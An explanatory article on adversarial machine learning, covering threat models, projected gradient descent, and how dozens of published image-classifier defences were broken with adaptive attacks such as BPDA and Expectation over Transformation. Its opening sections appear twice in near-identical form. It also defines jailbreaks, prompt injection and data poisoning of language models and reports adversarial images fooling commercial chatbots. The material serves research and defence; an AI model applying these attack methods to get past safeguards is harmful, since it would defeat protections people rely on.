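# Maturity and robustness of defences in adversarial machine learning

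## What is a defence in adversarial machine learning, and when does it count as robust?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, traces demonstrations of attacks on learned spam filters back to 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them, usually soon after publication. Researchers disagree about whether the field is nonetheless settling on designs that work.

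A defence is a change to a model, its training or the system around it, meant to make attacks fail. It is hard to show that a defence works, because that claim also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

### An attack on an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label. A small colour photograph, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these to compute a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered version that it labels incorrectly, although a human eye cannot tell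 the two apart.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered photographs very slightly until AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them all ostriches. In a test on handwritten digits, small changes chosen to fool the model reduced its accuracy to 0%, while random noise about 16 times as large, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%. This ruled out general sensitivity to noise as the explanation.

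Why should the choice matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Suppose the score is a plain weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, where every weight has size 0.01 and some are positive and some negative. Inputs run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

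3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller than before, although each pixel changes by the same amount. If the correct label leads its rival by 0.5, the chosen change flips the answer, but a random one almost certainly doesn't.

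This fully explains the attack on a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack, with a larger budget of 0.25 per pixel, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, however, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the response bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. The example shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it is a poor guide to what else happens inside a deep network.

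### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

No model can withstand an attacker who can do anything. For example, an attacker who can repaint a whole photograph of a panda can turn it into a picture of a dog, and "dog" is then the right answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim.

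Some attackers want the model to give any wrong label, and others want a particular one. In malware detection, the only error of interest is often a malicious program classified as harmless.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model and its weights, to black-box access, which means only the ability to send queries and see outputs. Black-box access can be enough for a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the real target, where many of them still work.

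The threat model usually limits the attacker to a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest allowed change to an input. A norm measures the size of the change, and two norms are common.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none of them by much.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The attacker can spend this budget on a few large changes or spread it thinly.

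The perturbation in the linear example has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence that is claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5. By their rule, an attack using the linear example's perturbation would not count as a break, because the perturbation exceeds the claimed limit, though the result might still be worth knowing.

The budget also has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per pixel. Any budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 70% figure could only mean that the earlier paper's attack was weak.

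Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm budget ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets give a highly limited picture of the threat, but defend them as a minimum because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems to me a good reason to study budgets, but a good score within a budget is little evidence that a model will withstand attacks such as cropping.

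## What is a defence in adversarial machine learning, and when does it count as robust?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, traces demonstrations of attacks on learned spam filters back to 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them, usually soon after publication. Researchers disagree about whether the field is nonetheless settling on designs that work.

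A defence is a change to a model, its training or the system around it that is meant to make attacks fail. It is hard to show that a defence works, because the claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### An attack on an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to the human eye but gets a wrong label.

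Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and coined the term. They altered photographs very slightly until AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. A test on handwritten digits ruled out general sensitivity to noise as the explanation. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, but fell to 0% under changes about a sixteenth as large that were chosen to fool the model.

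Why should the choice matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Suppose the score is a plain weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, where every weight has size 0.01 and some are positive and some negative. Inputs run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

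3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. This is 55 times smaller than the effect of the chosen change, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. If the correct label leads its rival by 0.5, the chosen change flips the answer, but the random one almost certainly does not.

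This explanation is complete for a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with a larger budget of 0.25 per pixel. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the response of deep networks is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. The linear example shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it explains little else about what happens inside a deep network.

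### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

No model withstands an attacker who can do anything. An attacker who can repaint a whole photograph of a panda can turn it into a picture of a dog, and "dog" is then the right answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there is often no experiment that could contradict the claim.

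Some attackers want any wrong label and others want a particular one. In malware detection, the defender may care about only one error, labelling a malicious program as harmless.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its weights, to black-box access, meaning only the ability to send queries and see outputs. Having only black-box access hinders an attacker less than it might seem. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the real target.

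A perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits what the attacker can do. It is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A norm measures the size of the change, and two norms are common.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none of them by much.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The attacker can spend this budget on a few large changes or spread it thinly.

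The perturbation in the linear example has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical defence whose designers claim robustness up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5. By their rule, an attack on this defence using the linear example's perturbation would not count as a break, because it exceeds the claimed limit, though the result might still be worth knowing.

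The budget also has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per pixel. Any budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier, so the 70% reflected a weak attack.

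Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a budget ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets give a highly limited picture of the threat, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. But a good score within a budget is little evidence that a model can withstand changes such as cropping.

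### Searching for the worst case

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number L that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. The attacker wants to raise the same number. For a model f, an input x with correct label y, and a change δ, the worst-case loss is

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input increases. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack runs as follows.

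1. Start from the original picture plus a random change that lies inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each input by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: wherever an input has moved further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. Values must also stay within the range of a real image, a detail that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes in its account of such attacks. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.)
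4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times. A thorough attacker then starts again from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

Each round replaces x with Π(x + α · sign ∇L), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels, steps of 2 levels, and either 7 or 20 rounds. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. One step is enough for a linear model, whose gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the picture changes, so taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one finds points with higher loss.

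Experiments give some reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at different points but with nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such a search would miss.

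Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed attack. In practice, researchers report the share under the strongest attack they tried, which can be much higher. Mądry and colleagues tested a single network that they had hardened by training it on attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 rounds of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 rounds. Any published robust accuracy that is measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

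### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Ten thousand randomly chosen photographs give an estimate of 95% accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Robustness, however, is a claim about every allowed change to a photograph. If each of the 3,072 values in a small picture can change by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 possible settings, and the picture has roughly 10^3780 allowed versions.

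Random sampling from that set is unlikely to find the harmful versions if they are rare. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. In the linear example, fewer than one random pattern in a hundred million would raise the score by 0.1, but an attacker can raise it by 0.96 by using the weights to choose the pattern.

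One adversarial example inside the budget shows that the model is not robust on that input. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attacker took too few steps, chose a poor step size or followed the wrong loss. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. For some models, researchers can prove this mathematically for the whole budget. Without such a proof, the only available support is that skilled attackers tried hard and failed.

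Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule for ciphers, is that a system must stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to learned models. They assume the attacker knows the defence algorithm, and they allow the defender only a small secret that is easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal. Random numbers generated afresh for every query qualify, but a fixed random vector added to each output does not, because an attacker who can predict the clean output can find the vector by subtraction.

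The principle implies testing a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the model receives it. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and ordinary PGD fails. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and continue the attack. Standard attacks with default settings come from work on older defences, so their failure against a new defence may not be evidence that it is secure. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against a black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold.

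This standard is demanding, and a defence that fails it can still stop attackers who only know simple methods, such as blurring an image. But a developer who relies on such a defence is assuming that attackers won't learn better methods, and that assumption can become false without any change to the model.

### Language models and training data

The same vocabulary now covers attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly. Poisoning is tampering with a model's training, most often its training data, so that the finished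 model misbehaves.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no natural ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that researchers needed this limit for image classifiers because an attack had to preserve the original content. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A developer who wants a language model never to give out certain information wants this for every possible input, so a limit on the size of the change has no purpose. Success is also harder to define than for a classifier, where a wrong label is a matter of fact, because deciding whether text is "harmful" takes judgement, which researchers often hand to another language model. Gradients are also much less useful to attackers because text comes in discrete pieces, and people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand than automated methods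 do.

### Two readings of the record

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues hoped that robust deep networks "may be within current reach". The years since then support two quite different stories.

One explanation for why defences fail is that the science is young. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, acknowledges that attacks are easy and that defences regularly fail soon after publication. It compares this to cryptography in the 1990s, which settled down once people better understood how attack and defence interact, and expects the same process to take years in machine learning. The strength of this argument depends on how alike the two fields are.

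Rando and colleagues interpret the same record as a cycle that isn't converging. They argue that even the "toy" problem of small, norm-bounded changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the field has moved on to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They acknowledge that newer models seem harder to attack than their predecessors, and that the new problems may look worse only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. But they reply that models have improved in the average case and hardly at all in the worst case, which is what robustness concerns.

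## How have published defences been broken?

An early defence for image classifiers stopped a known attack almost completely, and its designers took this as evidence of robustness. Eight months later, two other researchers made the attack work again with a few small changes. Much of the work over the next decade followed the same pattern, though with better tests.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that their training method cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. The method works on the last step of a classifier, where a function called softmax turns the labels' scores, called logits and written z, into probabilities:

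pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Defensive distillation first trains a network with all logits divided by a "temperature" T, for example 100. It then trains a second network, also at temperature T, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network is deployed without the division.

During training, the network compensates for the division by learning logits about T times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of each picture's logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division, logits this large push the softmax outputs very close to 0 or 1. If the correct label's logit is 5 higher than that of its only rival, the rival has a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the picture changes that probability. If the gap is 500, the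 probability is about 10^−217, which a computer typically stores as zero. It stays zero when the picture changes slightly, so the gradient disappears too. Papernot and colleagues measured gradients smaller by a factor of 10^30 and used this to explain their method's success.

Dividing every logit by 100 never changes which label comes first, so an attacker can restore the division that defensive distillation removes after training. Carlini and Wagner added this step to an existing attack, made two other minor changes, and raised its success rate on handwritten digits from 0.45% to 96.4%. The attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The distilled network was no harder to fool than an ordinary one, on which the same attack succeeded for 86% of images, although Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks.

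In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This was a second existing attack, and it depends on the kind of gradient that distillation removes, so its failure says little about an attacker who restores the gradient. Carlini and Wagner followed with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on distilled and ordinary networks alike. The ℓ2 version looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

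‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ ).

The first term keeps the new image x′ close to the original x. The second falls as the logit for label t rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once t's logit is larger by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Because the formula uses logits instead of probabilities, a saturated softmax does not affect it.

### Ten detectors

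By 2017 some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from the first seven papers to propose them. Six were much weaker than reported, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector, because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. One had caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple methods. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural images.

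An attacker who knows about the detector can beat all ten. Several of them are second neural networks, which their designers trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones. The attacker then has to satisfy two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one additional label, "adversarial", whose score is

(D + 1) · maxⱼ zⱼ,

where D is positive when the detector raises an alarm and negative when it does not. With an alarm, the additional label beats all the others. Without one, the ordinary labels compete as before. An attack that makes this merged classifier return an ordinary wrong label has therefore fooled both networks. It worked on every image of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

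Another detector relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST data. It used principal component analysis, which expresses each picture as a sum of patterns, ordered from those along which natural pictures vary most to those along which they vary least. The last patterns had unusually large weights in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST these patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always zero in a natural digit. Existing attacks put small values there because nothing penalised this. An attacker can avoid those patterns, and the difference did not exist on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

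The most resistant scheme ran each picture through the network 30 times, with different neurons randomly switched off each time, and rejected pictures whose predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the merged-classifier attack, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures. Had they stopped there, they would have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. They found that the detector's score was on a scale that gave their optimiser trouble, so they wrote a new loss that added up the attacker's goal over many fixed random versions of the network. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and named randomness as the most promising direction for future work.

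### Nine defences at one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine was a detector that had not been proposed as a defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a defect that hides useful gradients from an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, each under the threat model stated in its own paper.

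They distinguished three ways in which a defence can obscure its gradients.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences. Each gradient is correct for one random draw, and the next draw will be different.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop before they classify. A gradient passing back through the loop is multiplied at every round, and a hundred rounds that each halve it leave about 10^−30 of the original.

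| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from others inside the network | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
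| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Shifts and rescales the picture at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more likely | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a close match from a generative model | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
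| Adversarial training | Trains on fresh attacks | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks, some from an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of full-size photographs, and a generative model is a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. Most rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or eight brightness levels. Cascade adversarial training has half of that, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN have ℓ2 budgets.)

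The two defences without obfuscated gradients had made claims that Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. Both train on attacks.

### What happens when a defence rounds the pixels

One of the input transformations was bit-depth reduction, the pixel rounding described in the previous section. Suppose the defence rounds every value to the nearest tenth, so a pixel of 0.43 reaches the network as 0.4. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixel is the gradient with respect to the rounded pixel multiplied by the slope of the rounding function. That slope is zero except at the jumps, so PGD doesn't change any pixels and the robust accuracy looks excellent.

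Nothing has happened to the adversarial examples. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can raise the pixel from 0.43 to 0.461, and the network now receives 0.5. A change of 0.031 has become a change of 0.1. Other pixels start too far from a jump to cross it, and their changes disappear. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 31% of them will cross. Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01. The attacker's best change now moves the score by about

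3,072 × 0.01 × 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.96,

the same amount as without any rounding. In this example the defence removes the gradient and gives no protection at all.

The calculation also suggests a remedy. Averaged over many pixels, rounding passes on a change of 0.031 as a change of 0.031, so for the attacker's purposes it behaves like a step with slope 1. Athalye and colleagues call their technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the troublesome step and f the network behind it. At each round, the attacker

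1. runs the picture x through the real defence, including g, and obtains f(g(x));
2. works backwards through f as usual to find how the loss depends on g(x);
3. replaces g by a smooth function that behaves similarly, here g(x) ≈ x with slope 1, and applies the resulting gradient to x.

With steps of two brightness levels, the pixel at 0.43 goes to about 0.438, then 0.446, then 0.454. The first two steps don't affect the network, but the attacker keeps these changes, and the third step crosses the jump. These steps without effect are one reason to expect BPDA to need more rounds than an attack with exact gradients. The real g has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times weaker.

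Thermometer encoding represents a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000, with one digit for each tenth of brightness. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. In the same evaluation, adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as that, so the one they used had to be defective. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%.

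### Averaging over randomness

BPDA does not help when the defence changes at every query. One ICLR defence rescaled each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random positions, giving about 12,500 possible arrangements. A change that fools the network in one arrangement may fail in another. The designers attacked a small fixed set of arrangements, measured 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over a much larger set "computationally impossible".

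The attacker does not need to go through all of them. The goal is a change that works on average over the random transformation t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

A few random draws per step give a usable estimate of the right-hand side, and errors in different steps tend to cancel out. This technique, called Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Ten draws per step were enough against the defence that switches off neurons at random, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step computed from a single draw.

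Randomness had looked like the most promising direction a year earlier. It may still be useful, but these results remove the main reason to think it would stop an informed attacker, who only needs an attack that works despite the noise and doesn't have to predict it.

Athalye and colleagues' third technique, for defences that run a loop, is to search only among inputs that the loop should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN searches for the picture closest to the input that a generative model G can produce from a short list of numbers z. Instead of working backwards through this search, the attacker looks directly for a z whose picture G(z) is close to the original but gets a wrong label. Such pictures exist, at 1.46 times the average distance needed against an undefended network. Defense-GAN should in theory return them unchanged, but its search is imprecise and alters them slightly, which is often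 enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time. This is the partial break, and the defence's imprecise search is one reason it was not complete.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

These studies changed how researchers test defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defence papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They also attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one without needing new techniques. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their attempts were inadequate for reasons that differed from case to case.

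One defence appeared more robust than it was because the attack used to test it stopped too early, not because of any flaw in the gradients. The defence trains several networks to disagree with each other in their less likely answers, in the hope that no single change will fool them all. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The test used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if all ten steps went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and three random restarts brought it to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and moves back towards the original, and after a few repetitions accuracy fell to zero.

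**Unstable arithmetic.** Another defence gives each label a binary codeword and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then picks the label with the closest codeword, as in an error-correcting code. Reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and still close to 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey. The designers had cited the steep fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to the implementation, which squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm. These steps are mathematically harmless but destroy the gradient when computed numerically. Removing the superfluous operations brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming at each of the nine wrong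 labels in turn, with five restarts each, brought it under 5%.

A defence can look stronger than it is when the attack used to test it pursues the wrong goal. The most careful of the thirteen defences uses adversarial training to train a separate detector for each label. A picture that the classifier labels "dog" must also satisfy the dog detector. Tramèr and colleagues write that its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and they initially expected it to survive. The designers' adaptive attack first made the classifier give a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-label detectors. But if the classifier's label is "dog", the attack gains nothing from the part of its budget used to raise the ship detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target label in advance, made the classifier give that label, and then worked only on the matching detector.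 Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence it fell from 55% to 37%, and they gave reasons to think 37% was close to the true figure.

One paper had a smaller fault in its code for PGD, which omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient. For a confident classifier the raw gradient can be 0.00001 or less, so the attack barely changed the picture. Another defence, *k*-Winners-Take-All, deliberately destroyed its gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer, which makes the output jump after tiny changes to the picture. Its reported accuracy was 50% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of the picture at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

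In this last case, adversarial training alone would have left the model with far higher accuracy under attack. The same thing had happened with thermometer encoding, which ended at 30% while adversarial training alone gave about 50%. It happened again with ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its adversarially trained version ended at 32%, against more than 40% for adversarial training alone on the same network. Adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses, and a defence that weakens attacks also weakens the one used in its own training, so the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

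The researchers behind twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that copying a successful attack from an earlier study is not enough to test a defence, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Defences that adapt to each input

Most of the defences so far finish changing the model before an attack begins. A later group runs an optimisation for each picture, either to clean the picture before classifying it or to adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of these on CIFAR-10 and found that the original papers had overstated the robustness of all nine. These defences are awkward to attack because the optimisation can involve dozens of steps, and BPDA becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows.

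Many of the nine were built on a model that already had adversarial training, so the useful comparison is with that model alone. One such defence adds a layer that is supposed to pull disturbed inputs back to a stable point. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57.8%, about four percentage points higher than the underlying model's. Part of the test ran AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, on the underlying model and then tried the resulting pictures on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to find an adversarial example. It failed often because the underlying model was fairly robust, so most of the supposed attacks were unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues used an attack that always returns its most damaging attempt. Accuracy with the added layer was then 52.2%, slightly worse than the underlying model's 53.9% in the same test.

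Three others also weakened the model underneath them. A fifth fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as its underlying model. Where the underlying model had no robustness of its own, the results varied. One defence fell from a reported 51% to 3.7%, and took 518 times as long to classify a picture. Another, which uses a generative model to clean the input in many small steps, fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. The undefended model scored zero, so the cleaning did help, but it made classification 176 times slower, and 33.7% is well below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation per picture.

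PGD, an attack from the 2010s, still works on current products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and gave the altered pictures to commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to the chatbots' inner workings. In hundreds of attempts to make a chatbot mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. This is evidence that the many published defences have not yet given widely used systems reliable protection against PGD. It does not count as breaking a published defence, because nobody had claimed that these systems would withstand such pictures.

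### How much the count proves

Distillation, the ten detectors, the seven ICLR defences, Tramèr's thirteen and Croce's nine add up to forty defences from 37 papers. About thirty of those papers had passed peer review at a conference or workshop. Reviewers evidently could not tell a robust defence from a broken one by reading the paper, partly because several of the faults were visible only in the code.

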